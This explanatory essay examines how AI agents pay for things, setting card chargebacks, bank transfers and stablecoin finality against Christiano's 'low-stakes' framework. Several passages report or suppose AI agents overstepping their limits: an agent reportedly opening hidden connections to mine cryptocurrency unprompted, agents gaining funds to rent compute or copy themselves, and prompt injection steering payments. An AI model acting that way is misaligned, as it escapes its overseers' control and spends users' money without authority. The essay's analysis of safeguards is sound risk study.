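# Irreversible payments and financial authority delegated to AI agents

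## Agents that spend money and the idea of low stakes

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions towards a goal a user has set. Since 2025, agents have increasingly made payments. They book travel, reorder stock, buy access to data and move cryptocurrency, mostly with money that belongs to the person or company that set the task. The UK Government's *Modernising payment services consultation*, from July 2026, describes agents that find products, compare options, start purchases and complete the payment for consumers and businesses. When an agent buys the wrong thing, the payment method often determines whether the mistake is a nuisance or a permanent loss. A cardholder can sometimes get money back months later, but a cryptocurrency transfer can become impossible to recover within seconds.

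Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a summary of research with the data firm Artemis, divides agent payments into two kinds. In the first, an agent shops for a person at ordinary consumer prices, and cards work well. In the second, one program pays another for a data query or some computing time, usually well under a dollar at a time. Stablecoins, which are cryptocurrency tokens that their issuers promise to redeem at a fixed value, suit these payments better because a fixed card fee would take most or all of each one. The most widely used protocol for the second kind is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase began in 2025 and which attaches a payment to an ordinary web request. After removing wash trades and tests, Visa counts 109.6 million x402 transactions up to April 2026, worth about $15.0 million in total, or about 14 cents each on average.

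It is unclear how much of this comes from agents. Hodge's *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026) estimates that x402 handled roughly $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements on three blockchains, but concludes that most of the volume was not agentic and much of it was not commerce. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also rejects the settlement count as a measure of adoption, because an interested party can fake settlements. By July 2026, x402 volumes had tapered off and OpenAI had withdrawn its shopping pilot, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026).

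Consumer shopping seems to be moving the other way. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Mastercard's head of product described a turning point and attributed it to mass-market personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. In a Mastercard demonstration that fairly illustrates what people now delegate, the owner of a small snack business gives her agent a $400 budget to build and run a social media campaign. The agent pays for the advertising space and buys the images, music and script.

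### Credential, rail and permission

An agent needs a credential, a payment rail and permission before it can spend money. The credential shows the payment system that a request comes from someone entitled to draw on an account. It can be a card number, a token standing in for one, or the private key of a cryptocurrency wallet. The payment rail is the system that carries money from payer to payee, such as a card network, a bank transfer scheme or a blockchain. The permission defines what the agent may do with the credential, up to what amount and for how long.

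An agent doesn't need to own money to spend it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) calls the assumption that it does the first mistake people make about agents as corporate spenders. Some products still give agents their own balance. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) covers the stablecoin wallets for agents, with spending controls, that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare announced. One advantage of a separate balance is that the agent can't spend more than has been put into it.

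Permission is the hardest of the three to get right. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, while payment systems follow fixed rules and need a definite instruction. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) propose separating the two in layers. In the top layer, the agent interprets the user's aim and proposes a payment. A middle layer of fixed rules checks the proposal against spending limits, legal screening, and the user's mandate, a signed digital record of what the user has authorised. The bottom layer moves the money without reinterpreting the instruction. They present this as a design principle rather than a description of existing systems, and they see the main risk as adaptive software making irreversible payments without proper controls.

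Card networks already impose something like the middle layer by contract. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), Visa requires a platform that offers agent payments to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records.

Such checks can let through an authorised but wrong payment, meaning one that is within the agent's permissions but not what the user wanted. Davidovic and Tourpe give the example of a user who tells an agent to buy the latest book on some topic, at the best price, whenever it appears. If the agent buys a book the user would never have chosen, the payment still passes because the price is under the limit, the mandate covers books and the signature is valid. An outsider can also cause such a payment through prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it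 to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions.

### Push, pull and the point of no return

Payment rails differ in who starts the payment. In a push payment, such as a wire, instant transfer or cryptocurrency transfer, the payer tells its own bank or wallet to send funds. In a pull payment, the payee collects from the payer's account. The ECB's *Glossary of Terms Related to Payment, Clearing and Settlement Systems* (2008) describes a direct debit as a payment that the payee starts under an authorisation the payer gave earlier. Card payments are also pull payments. The merchant sends the payment details to its own bank, the acquirer, which forwards the request through the card network to the cardholder's bank, the issuer.

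PXP's *Push Payments*, an entry in the payment company's glossary, notes that the distinction between push and pull payments affects fraud, dispute rights and liability. This is largely because a merchant that collects through a card network has to accept the network's rules, which can require it to return money. The recipient of a push payment has usually made no such promise to anyone on the payer's side. The distinction also changes what an agent can get wrong, because an agent that pushes money has to specify the recipient and amount itself, and the payment goes straight through even if either is wrong.

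A payment instruction is followed by several steps that a shopper never sees. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from the CPMI, the central banks' standard-setting committee for payments, defines authorisation as the consent to carry out a transaction. During clearing, the institutions transmit and reconcile the payment messages, and may offset what they owe one another. Settlement then discharges the obligation. It becomes final at a legally defined moment, when the transfer is irrevocable and unconditional. Before that, a transfer may be provisional, meaning someone still has the right to revoke it. With a card, the issuer approves the purchase within seconds and the banks settle later. On a blockchain, these steps are reduced to signing the transaction and having the network confirm it.

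Banks and their customers mean slightly different things by a final payment. A card payment can be final between the two banks while the cardholder still has months to dispute it, and a successful dispute sends the money back as a new transfer. The customer's meaning is the one that matters to someone who has delegated spending to an agent. In that sense, a payment is final once nobody can undo it without the recipient's consent or a legal order.

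A payment can be returned in several ways, which differ mainly in whose agreement they need. In a refund, the payee returns the money voluntarily. In a chargeback, the cardholder disputes the payment with the card issuer, and if the dispute succeeds, the card network's rules require the merchant's side to return the money even if the merchant objects. In a recall, which applies to bank transfers, the payer's bank asks the payee's bank to send the money back. Because this is a request, it often fails if the recipient refuses or has already moved the funds. "Reversal" covers all of these, along with court orders and releases from escrow.

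### Christiano's definition of low stakes

Reversal matters so much here because it bears on an older question in AI safety, which is when it is acceptable to let an imperfect system act and correct it afterwards. In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined the favourable case, which he called low-stakes, as a situation where a few decisions alone never matter much. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

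Christiano wanted a research problem that left out sudden disasters. If the stakes are low, developers don't have to foresee every difficult case before deployment. When the system handles something new badly for a while, they can train it on the results, and its mistakes do little harm in the meantime. They still have to choose a good training objective so that the system learns the right thing from its mistakes.

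The formal version runs as follows. A system makes T decisions in a row. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility (the value of the outcome, averaged over the ways things might turn out) if the system gives output y at step t and then behaves at every later step as an aligned system would, that is, one that does what its users want. Two quantities describe the setting:

- ρ is a bound on the difference any one decision can make, so that U_t(y) − U_t(y′) is never more than ρ for any two outputs y and y′.
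- k is the delay before correction. Developers can train the system on everything up to step t before it has to make decision t + k.

The low-stakes goal is then to achieve total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved, where O means "up to a constant factor".

The definition of U_t assumes good behaviour after each decision, so it isolates the damage from that decision that later good decisions cannot repair. By this measure, an agent that signs up for an unwanted subscription has done little harm if a better-behaved agent would cancel it the next day. The definition also makes the total shortfall against the aligned model equal to the sum of the shortfalls at each step. Each of those is at most ρ, so a system that never learned anything could fall short by as much as ρT.

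A system that learns should do better, so the total shortfall it is permitted grows only in proportion to √T, where T is the number of decisions. If the number of decisions quadruples, the permitted total doubles and the shortfall per decision halves. Christiano takes this rate from online learning, the theory of systems that learn while they act. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, provably achieves this rate in that setting when the loss function is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped. The loss functions of neural networks are not convex, and Christiano has a heuristic argument for them but no proof.

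For payments, the most important part of the formula is ρk, the most that one decision can lose multiplied by the number of decisions made before anyone can correct the system. It measures the damage possible before correction. If ρk is as large as everything the user has at stake, the user could lose all of it without violating the formula's guarantee. Good average behaviour in the long run does not help if the first k decisions have emptied the account. Because the possible damage depends on the product, a setting can tolerate large decisions if correction is immediate, or slow correction if each decision is trivial.

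### Reading ρ and k as payment terms

A spending cap lowers ρ because it limits what any single payment can cost. Fast detection lowers k, but only if someone then stops the agent or withdraws its credential. Reversal removes part of a loss that has already happened.

k counts decisions, not days. Someone who reads a card statement once a month may catch a shopping agent's error after two or three purchases. Visa envisions agents that transact thousands of times an hour, and even a same-day check on one of those would leave a very large k. Tiny payments are therefore not necessarily low-stakes. According to InfoQ, the controls in Cloudflare's wallets limit single payments but not sequences of them, so they lower ρ and leave k unchanged. A daily or monthly limit caps the total directly, at least until the period ends and the allowance renews.

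A right to dispute a payment helps only if the user notices the error before the right expires. When detection is slow, wrong payments accumulate while the deadline for disputing the earliest ones passes. Even a successful reversal does not always eliminate the loss. A chargeback can refund the user by moving the cost to a merchant who delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

The translation is only approximate. Christiano's delay ends with a better system, whereas a user who cancels a card stops the losses but doesn't improve the agent, since retraining is up to the company that built the model. His ρ also measures every kind of harm, including those a spending cap doesn't limit. The snack maker's agent could stay within its $400 and still publish an advertisement that ruins her reputation. It could also disclose the key to a wallet, a single decision that would put the whole balance at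 risk even though the agent had paid nobody.

The widest gap is in scope. Christiano's condition requires that all AI systems taken together be unable to corrupt their own training quickly or to seize resources from people, whereas a wallet limit covers only one agent's money. A million agents running on the same model could make the same mistake at the same time, each within its cap, and Davidovic and Tourpe list correlated behaviour among the risks of agent payments. Christiano also warned that serious harm could build up through many small steps. So payment safeguards might make an agent's spending low-stakes for its owner and still leave the world well short of low stakes in Christiano's sense.

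The narrower aim is still worth pursuing, and the definition suits it in one respect. It makes low stakes a property of the setting rather than the model, so banks, card networks and wallet providers can change ρ and k without waiting for agents to become more reliable. To some extent the market already divides payments sensibly, with consumer purchases on cards, which allow disputes, and payments of fractions of a dollar on stablecoins, which mostly do not. But the technology doesn't enforce this division. Roberts reports that x402 can carry either a card payment or a stablecoin payment, whichever the two sides agree on. Small payments are also the ones agents make fastest. The remaining question is which combination of rail, cap and recourse keeps ρk small.

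## Four views on how agents should be allowed to pay

Companies, banks and researchers have proposed roughly four ways to control an agent's spending, and the same company can be involved in more than one. Google, for example, began the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 and built it around card-style disputes. Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) also lists Google, along with American Express, among the companies joining the foundation that will govern x402, where payments are normally final.

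### Keep agents on payments that can be reversed

The card networks would rather adapt their existing dispute system than build a new one. The AP2 specification makes the fullest argument for this. Online payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a page they trust. When an agent buys instead, the bank can't tell from the payment alone whether the user authorised that purchase, whether the agent misread the request or invented a product detail, or who is responsible for the mistake. The specification predicts that unless these questions are settled, banks will hesitate to approve agents' payments, merchants will face more fraud and users will be reluctant to delegate.

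They propose keeping accountability as close as possible to existing rules and processes, basing it on signed evidence of what the user authorised, and in nearly all cases assigning it to a user, merchant or issuer rather than to the agent. In a dispute, the merchant can add the user's signed mandate to the evidence it would submit today. The card network, or whoever is judging the case, then decides whether the user approved the final cart and whether the merchant delivered what was in it. The first version of AP2 focused on card payments with the user present and left full support for push payments until later.

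Visa and Mastercard are adding their own ways to identify agents and record instructions. Visa vets the companies that supply agents and replaces card details with tokens tied to a particular agent, so that only an authorised agent can pay with them. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent system lets the parties to a dispute check the details of a transaction while seeing only the information they need.

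The main attraction of this approach is that it doesn't require agents to be reliable. A cardholder can dispute a payment after a mistake, using a procedure that banks have run for decades. Merchants or their banks lose money when a dispute goes against them, so both also have a reason to prevent errors. Familiar protection could matter a great deal for adoption. Mastercard's *Encoding trust* reports that only one in ten consumers are willing to let an agent complete a purchase autonomously, and identifies this reluctance, rather than the technology, as what is holding agents back. Mastercard earns money from card payments and has an interest in that diagnosis, but the figure is low enough to take seriously.

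The signed record can help merchants as much as users. In one of AP2's dispute scenarios, an agent picks blue shoes instead of red ones. If the user signed the final cart without noticing, the signature is evidence that they accepted the blue shoes. If the agent bought the shoes on its own, against the user's signed instructions, those instructions are evidence in the user's favor. AP2 doesn't list a scenario in which an agent follows the signed instructions and still buys something the user didn't want. It also leaves each payment network to write its own liability rules.

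### Allow final payments within hard limits

The case for final payments predates AI agents. In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that introduced the cryptocurrency, the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto argued that making payments reversible is expensive. Financial institutions can't avoid mediating disputes, so the payments they process are never completely final. Mediation raises the cost of transactions and rules out very small ones. Sellers whose services can't be returned also lose the option of accepting irreversible payments.

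Nakamoto also complained that reversible payments spread the need for trust. If customers can take their money back, merchants have to be wary of them and ask for more information than the sale would otherwise need. Even then, merchants accept some fraud as unavoidable. Cash avoids these problems but only works in person. Nakamoto therefore proposed electronic payments that would be computationally impractical to reverse, to protect sellers, and suggested that routine escrow could protect buyers.

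This argument applies well to much of what agents buy. An agent that pays for a stock quote can't give the quote back after reading it. If payments were easy to reverse, anyone willing to file a dispute could get the data for free.

*x402* (Reppel, Caspers and colleagues, 2025), Coinbase's white paper on the protocol, puts the typical card fee at 30 cents plus 2.9%, with chargebacks possible for up to 120 days. At that rate, the fee exceeds the price of any sale below about 31 cents. The paper's example prices include two cents for a market data request and half a cent for classifying an image. The card fee on the two-cent request would be about 15 times its price, even without a dispute. If a dispute took five minutes of a clerk's time at $24 an hour, handling it would cost $2, which is the revenue from 100 such requests.

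By their account, an x402 payment on Coinbase's Base network settles in about 200 milliseconds, with a network fee below a hundredth of a cent. Coinbase's *Introducing x402* puts fees on such networks at one cent, which would be twice the price of classifying the image. The smallest payments are therefore practical only if fees stay near the lower figure or someone else covers them. According to the cryptocurrency news site CryptoSlate, Coinbase's settlement service charges no fee for x402 payments.

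Reppel and colleagues also promise "no fraud risks", which is too strong. Finality protects sellers from dishonest buyers, but a seller can still take the money and deliver nothing. The merchant can choose to send a refund, but the x402 network cannot reverse the payment. CryptoSlate compares x402 to cash for this reason. It considers finality an advantage for rapid data requests, where chargebacks would be ruinous, but a drawback for consumer purchases that need buyer protection.

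Hard limits are meant to make this risk tolerable. The user decides in advance how much they can afford to lose, rather than trying to recover a bad payment afterward. Someone who puts $20 in a wallet for data purchases can lose at most $20. The limit has to come from the user's side, though. Each x402 payment request contains a maximum amount, but the seller sets it, so it keeps the agent from paying more than the quoted price but doesn't prevent a bad purchase. According to CryptoSlate, the services that settle the payments enforce limits for each wallet, which is closer to what a user needs.

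### Have a person approve every purchase

Few organisations argue outright that a person should approve everything an agent buys, but several explain why a user might want to until the rules are clearer. In September 2026, six banks, including NatWest, Bank of America and ING, published principles for agent shopping. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) reports that the banks found customers enthusiastic about agents but worried that the agents would buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose money to scammers. Customers also didn't know whether they would be protected or whom to contact if something went wrong.

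The banks said agents can be riskier than ordinary online shopping in two ways. An agent may ask for the customer's card details and type them directly into websites, or it may steer the customer towards a payment method with weaker protection. The second risk limits how far users can rely on chargebacks, because the right to dispute card payments gives little protection if the agent can choose another payment method.

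Consumer advocates worry about which product an agent chooses as well as how it pays. In *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar*, published by the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports, its head of product research and development, Ginny Fahs, cites studies in which an item's position on the page or claims written to appeal to language models swayed agents. A person reviewing the purchase might catch a strange choice, but wouldn't necessarily know about better options the agent passed over.

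Banks also have a financial reason for caution. When a fraudster tricks someone in the UK into sending a bank transfer, the sending and receiving payment firms split the cost of reimbursement equally, up to £85,000. The law firm Freshfields (2026) warns that applying a similar rule to agents' payments could expose payment firms to significant total losses, because agents can authorise many payments quickly. It suggests that payment firms consider contracts to share the risk with agent developers. In the United States, the Consumer Bankers Association sees potential gaps in how the main consumer payment and credit laws apply when the consumer doesn't directly authorise a transaction at the point of sale, but it doesn't call for immediate new regulation.

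Approving each purchase closes much of this gap because a person again makes the decision at the moment of payment. The user can also catch mistakes before any money moves, so those mistakes don't require a refund. OpenAI chose this design for ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched in November 2026.

Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, predicts that requiring approval for every purchase won't last and argues that it shouldn't. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and the founder of Integria AI, calls an agent that works this way "a faster checkout button". In her view, the point of delegating is that the user approves an instruction once and the agent makes the later decisions. She would replace approval of each purchase with mandates that record the user's priorities as well as a price limit, rules that settle in advance who pays for an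 agent's mistakes, and a duty of loyalty to stop agents from quietly serving merchants or advertisers.

Her comparison is convincing for routine orders and for tiny payments, since nobody will approve thousands of data requests an hour. It is weaker for large, occasional purchases, because an agent that compares 40 hotels and asks once before booking still saves the user most of the work. Wagman also acknowledges that no rule currently determines who bears the loss when an agent stays within its spending authority but misunderstands the user. Until such a rule exists, it seems reasonable to keep requiring approval for expensive purchases. Users would still have to read what they approve, because a careless signature could lose them a later dispute, as with the blue shoes.

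### Treat money as access to everything else

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025), a position paper by Bill Marino and the computer scientist Ari Juels, focuses less on bad purchases than on what money allows an agent to do. Because cryptocurrency is easy to exchange for goods and services, Marino and Juels consider the ability to acquire it almost the same as the ability to acquire resources in general. They would classify mere access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability, AI safety researchers' term for an ability that suggests a capacity to cause great harm.

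They reason that money is useful for nearly any goal, so an agent whose goals differ from its user's could want more of it, even if those goals have nothing to do with money. It could use the money to rent computers, hire people or pay for more copies of itself. Researchers who test whether models can replicate themselves already check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

A spending cap does little about this. Reppel and colleagues give 50 cents a minute as an example price for renting a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs AI models. At that price, a $400 budget buys more than 13 hours of computing, which an agent could use to edit a video or to attack a website. The cap also covers only the wallet that the user knows about, not money that the agent earns elsewhere. Marino and Juels point out that agents might learn to use cryptocurrency without anyone giving them access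 to it. They cite researchers at Alibaba who found that an agent had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to.

Marino and Juels make this claim specifically about cryptocurrency. A bank can monitor a customer's payments, stop a transfer or freeze an account. On a blockchain, they argue, generally nobody can do so, and pseudonymous addresses make it harder to find the agent responsible. This contrast supports keeping agents on cards and bank transfers. To extend the worry to all money, one would have to show that banks would also miss harmful purchases. That is plausible for purchases such as server time and advertising, where the bank sees the merchant and the amount but not how the agent uses what it bought.

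Marino and Juels also take several objections seriously. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, exchanges can sometimes identify their customers, and better training may make agents safe enough that the danger is small. They accept that gaps in the blockchain's supposed irreversibility would make the harms milder, and they base several of their proposed defences on those gaps. Others might see these harms as familiar cryptocurrency crimes, now committed by agents. Marino and Juels reply that agents add scale and a tendency to err or to pursue goals nobody intended.

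They also call for research into payment controls such as spending limits, wallets that need a person's signature as well as the agent's, and reversible cryptocurrency transactions. They would explore human approval for unusual payments, but want researchers to study how an agent might trick people into approving them without thinking.

### Where the views meet and where they part

Keeping a record of what the user asked for is broadly supported. AP2 uses signed mandates, and PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that the six banks also want an auditable record. Wagman considers signed mandates necessary but not sufficient, because a signature proves what the user authorised but not that the agent understood it. Limits on agents are similarly uncontroversial. NatWest is one of the banks urging caution, but its *Agentic payments*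 describes agents that act within predefined permissions and boundaries.

Some supporters of x402 also want time for disputes before payments settle. In Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, Allen, Whiteside and colleagues write that agents often need delayed settlement to account for disputes and a single combined payment to simplify their accounts. They propose a version of x402 in which the agent signs a commitment to pay and the seller collects later, by card, bank transfer or stablecoin. In Cloudflare's trial, web crawlers pay one charge at the end of each day.

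Card fees are a weaker objection when small payments are combined. At the rates Reppel and colleagues quote, a thousand two-cent charges would cost about $300 in card fees, while a single $20 charge would cost 88 cents. But payments can be combined only if an agent buys repeatedly from the same seller or through a company that adds up its purchases. Cards are still impractical for a one-off two-cent purchase from an unfamiliar seller.

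A payment system can also require the user's approval for only some purchases. Under AP2, a merchant that receives a request for concert tickets "close to the stage" can bring the user back to choose between three kinds of seat, or supply the cheapest ones that qualify. Wagman suggests that a mandate could require the agent to ask before buying anything nonrefundable. This is probably the most useful compromise proposed, since it saves the user's attention for purchases that are hard to undo. But it only works if the agent, or some other check, recognises that a purchase is nonrefundable before it goes through.

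The remaining disagreements are largely about facts. The case for cards depends on whether a cardholder can reverse a purchase that was authorised but mistaken, as well as one that was fraudulent or never arrived, and on who bears the loss after a successful dispute. The case for final payments depends on whether spending caps still work when an agent makes thousands of payments, and whether escrow can protect buyers without bringing back the costly mediation that Nakamoto wanted to avoid.

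The value of human approval depends on how often agents fail. Most people would gladly check each purchase if agents got one in ten wrong, but they would soon stop reading the prompts if agents got only one in 10,000 wrong. Marino and Juels's concern depends on whether returning the money repairs the harm. If an agent rents computers and launches an attack from them, refunding the rental does not help the victims.

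## How card payments and bank transfers are reversed

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a $500 desk. The agent places the order, the shop's page freezes before confirming it, and the agent orders again. The shop accepts both orders, so the user pays $500 too much. However the agent paid, the easiest remedy is a refund from the shop. If the shop refuses, doesn't answer or turns out to be fake, the user has to rely on the rules of the payment method the agent used.

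### Finding a ground for a card dispute

With a card, the next step is to complain to the issuer. Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) explains that only the issuer can start a chargeback, and only on a ground that the network recognises. Visa and Mastercard sort their grounds into four similar groups, and a dispute over the second desk fits most of them only in particular circumstances.

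| Group | Typical complaint | Would it cover the second desk? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Someone used the card without the cardholder's permission | Only if the agent's order counts as unauthorised |
| Authorisation | The merchant took payment without the issuer's approval | No, because the issuer approved both payments |
| Processing errors | The merchant charged twice for one order, or charged the wrong amount | Yes if the shop has one order on record, no if it has two |
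| Consumer disputes | The goods never came, were faulty or fake, or went back without a refund | Yes if the desk never arrives, or if the user returns it and the shop owes a refund |

Neither network lets a buyer dispute a purchase simply because they regret it. If an agent orders two desks when the user wanted one, and the shop ships both, the shop has done what the agent asked, so the user's best hope is to return one. Visa's *Cancelled Merchandise/Services, Condition 13.7* covers cancelled services and returned goods. Its common causes of disputes include merchants that never credited a return and merchants that refuse returns but didn't properly disclose the policy. A merchant that showed a clear no-returns policy at checkout is therefore in a strong position, though the agent may have accepted that policy without the user seeing it.

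EU law lets consumers cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. *Cancelled Merchandise or Services 13.7*, a guide to the same condition from the dispute software company Quavo, includes sales that carry this right. A duplicate order could therefore be easier to reverse in Paris than in Chicago. The EU right doesn't cover some purchases an agent can make, such as custom-made goods and hotel bookings for fixed dates.

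Cardholders usually have 120 days to dispute a payment, according to *Visa Chargeback Dispute Rules, Fees & Time Limits (2026 Playbook)* (2025) by Chargeflow, which sells dispute-handling software to merchants. The 120 days normally start when the payment is processed, or on the expected delivery date if that is later. For goods that never arrive, Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language* sets an outer limit of 540 days after processing. These rules help someone whose agent books a holiday a year ahead with a company that then goes bankrupt.

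In the April 2024 edition of its rules, Visa (2024) gave issuers a shorter deadline of 75 days to file disputes about missing or declined authorisation. If the buyer has returned goods, the issuer can't file until 15 days after the buyer sends them back, which gives the merchant time to issue the refund.

### From provisional credit to a ruling

Suppose the user ships the second desk back, the shop keeps the money, and the issuer accepts the complaint. The issuer files a chargeback and gives the user a provisional credit, which it can withdraw if the shop wins the dispute. The network moves $500 from the acquirer to the issuer, and the acquirer then takes the money from the shop. According to Visa's guidelines for merchants, the acquirer has to cover the loss itself if the shop's account is empty. A card can therefore protect someone whose agent paid a shop that has since vanished.

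The shop can accept the chargeback or contest it with evidence. To defend the desk sale, it might show that it had already issued a refund or that the buyer agreed to a no-returns policy. When a buyer claims that nothing arrived, Visa asks the merchant to prove that the cardholder or another authorised person received the goods, or that the delivery date hasn't passed (*Merchandise/Services Not Received, Condition 13.1*).

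Merchants have less time to respond to a dispute than the network rules allow, because their payment processors keep part of the period for their own work. Visa gives acquirers 30 days. Adyen, a payment processor, gives merchants 18 days in most countries, and Chargeflow reports that Adyen allows only nine for domestic payments in the United States and Canada. A merchant that misses the deadline loses the dispute.

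If the acquirer contests a Mastercard chargeback, the $500 moves back to the shop's side. The issuer can then accept the loss or ask Mastercard to rule, though it may first have to go through pre-arbitration, a last exchange of arguments in which either bank can still accept the loss. An acquirer that ignores a pre-arbitration claim for 30 days loses automatically. If it ignores the later arbitration case for 10 days, the case goes to Mastercard for a ruling. The losing bank has 45 days to appeal.

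Visa handles fraud claims differently, assigning liability through automated checks. The merchant's side cannot contest a claim until pre-arbitration, and Adyen warns its customers that contesting it doesn't immediately return the money to the merchant.

Chargeflow's Visa timetable and one for Mastercard from Elavon, an acquirer, show how long a contested dispute over returned goods can last.

| Stage | Visa | Mastercard |
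|---|---|---|
| Cardholder complains to the issuer | Usually within 120 days | Usually within 120 days |
| Acquirer contests the chargeback | 30 days | 45 days |
| Issuer opens pre-arbitration | 30 days | 45 days |
| Acquirer responds | 30 days | 30 days |
| Issuer asks for a ruling | 10 days | 10 days |
| Longest total after the chargeback | 100 days | 130 days |

A cardholder who complained on the last permitted day could wait more than seven months from the purchase before Visa even received the case.

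Visa charges $600 for an arbitration ruling, and the losing side normally pays. A shop that concedes a $500 dispute loses $500, while one that goes to arbitration and loses is out $1,100. Leaving aside staff time, the shop should continue only if it has a better than 55% chance of winning. For a $50 payment, it would need a 92% chance. Arbitration is therefore of little use for small purchases, where the result often depends on which side gives up first.

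### What US law adds for consumers

Network rules bind banks and merchants. US cardholders also have legal rights against their own bank, and these rights differ between credit and debit cards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* puts a customer's liability for unauthorised transactions at typically $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card. The $500 limit can apply when a customer waits more than two business days to report a card they know is lost or stolen. Card network policies often remove this liability. The issuer repays the customer, then uses a chargeback to pass the loss to the merchant's side unless the merchant can prove that the cardholder authorised the payment.

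For credit cards, Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, also sets a procedure for billing errors:

- The cardholder writes to the issuer within 60 days after it sends the first statement showing the error.
- The issuer acknowledges the letter within 30 days, unless it has already resolved the complaint.
- It finishes its investigation within two billing cycles, and in no more than 90 days.

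During the investigation, the cardholder doesn't have to pay the disputed $500, and the issuer can't report it as overdue.

Billing errors include charges for goods that the buyer didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. A user who refuses the second desk may therefore have a better claim than one who takes delivery of it. Once the buyer has accepted the goods, a complaint about their quality is not a billing error.

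Regulation Z has a separate remedy for bad goods. A cardholder who has tried to settle the matter with the seller can raise the same complaint against the issuer. In general, the purchase has to exceed $50 and take place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home, and the claim can't exceed the amount still unpaid. State law determines where an online purchase takes place, so it is hard to predict whether this remedy applies to something an agent bought from a distant website.

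Regulation E covers debit cards and most other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. Its narrower list of errors includes unauthorised transfers, wrong amounts and the bank's own bookkeeping mistakes, but not disputes over what a seller delivered. The customer has 60 days from the statement to report an error, and can do so by phone. The bank then has 10 business days to investigate, or up to 45 days (90 for debit card purchases) if it provisionally credits the customer within those 10 business days.

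This procedure works well if the shop charged the card twice for one order. If the agent placed two orders, the bank carried out both payments correctly, and the user has to rely on the card network's rules for returned goods. The wait is also harder on debit card users than on credit card users, who haven't yet paid the disputed charge. The money has already left a debit card user's account, and what remains might not cover the rent.

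Businesses have much less legal protection. Regulation E applies only to consumer accounts, and most of Regulation Z applies only to consumer credit. The snack maker whose agent has a $400 advertising budget would depend mainly on the card network's rules and her contract with her bank.

### ACH payments and wires

Someone who pays by bank transfer usually has no claim over problems with what they bought. The rules cover mistakes in the payment itself, and they differ sharply between payment systems.

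The automated clearing house, or ACH, carries most US payroll and many bill payments, and it supports both push and pull payments. If the agent pushed $500 to the shop twice, the sender could reverse the duplicate under the rules of Nacha, the association that governs the network. The rules also allow reversals for a wrong recipient, a wrong amount, and a few timing errors. The reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days after the original payment settles. A sender can't use it to undo a correctly processed payment for a desk that turns out to be too wide.

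A reversal can also fail because it is a new payment in the opposite direction, which the recipient's bank can return if the account is empty or closed. The shop might also object that the second payment was for a second desk and wasn't a duplicate.

Consumers have more time if the shop pulled the money from their account. They can tell their bank that they didn't authorise the debit, and the bank can generally return it up to 60 days after settlement. For an unauthorised debit from a business account, the usual deadline is two banking days. A company that checks its agent's payments every Friday would be too late to return a debit from Monday.

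Wire transfers are harder to reverse. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, lets a sender cancel a payment order if the bank receives the cancellation in time to act on it before accepting the order. The sender's bank normally accepts the order by sending the payment on. After that, the sender generally needs the bank's agreement to cancel.

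Once the recipient's bank has accepted a payment, the payment can be reversed only if that bank agrees and the payment was either unauthorised or the result of one of three mistakes: the sender issued the order twice, paid someone who wasn't entitled to the money, or paid too much. The duplicate desk payment might qualify. The bank can still refuse, and if it agrees, its right to take the money back from its customer depends on the law of mistake and restitution.

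Under Article 4A, a recipient's bank can generally rely on the account number in a payment order even if the name belongs to someone else, provided the bank doesn't know about the mismatch. An agent that copies one digit of the account number wrongly could therefore pay a stranger even if it names the right shop.

Consumers who send money abroad through a remittance company or bank can often cancel within 30 minutes of paying under Regulation E's remittance rule, as long as the recipient hasn't already picked up the money or received it in an account. This helps if the agent alerts the user and the user reads the alert immediately, but not if the agent makes the payment overnight while the user is asleep.

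### Instant payments and direct debits

The two main instant payment systems in the United States are FedNow, which the Federal Reserve opened in 2023, and RTP, which the bank-owned Clearing House opened in 2017. Both deliver money within seconds at any hour and treat the payment as final. If the agent pays the shop twice, the user's bank can only ask for the second $500 back. Both systems allow single payments of up to $10 million, so any lower limit on an agent's payments has to come from the bank or the user.

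Consumers keep their rights against their own bank even when a payment is final between banks. If a thief gets into an account and sends an instant payment, Regulation E still applies, and the customer's bank may have to restore the money even though it can't get the payment back. This doesn't help with the second desk, because the user gave the agent access and the bank followed a valid instruction.

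Under the core consumer scheme for direct debits in SEPA, the European area for euro payments, a payer can demand the money back within eight weeks without giving a reason. The scheme's term for this is a refund, although the merchant can't refuse it. The payer's bank returns the money and recovers it from the merchant's bank, which collects it from the merchant. If the payer never authorised the debit, the deadline is 13 months.

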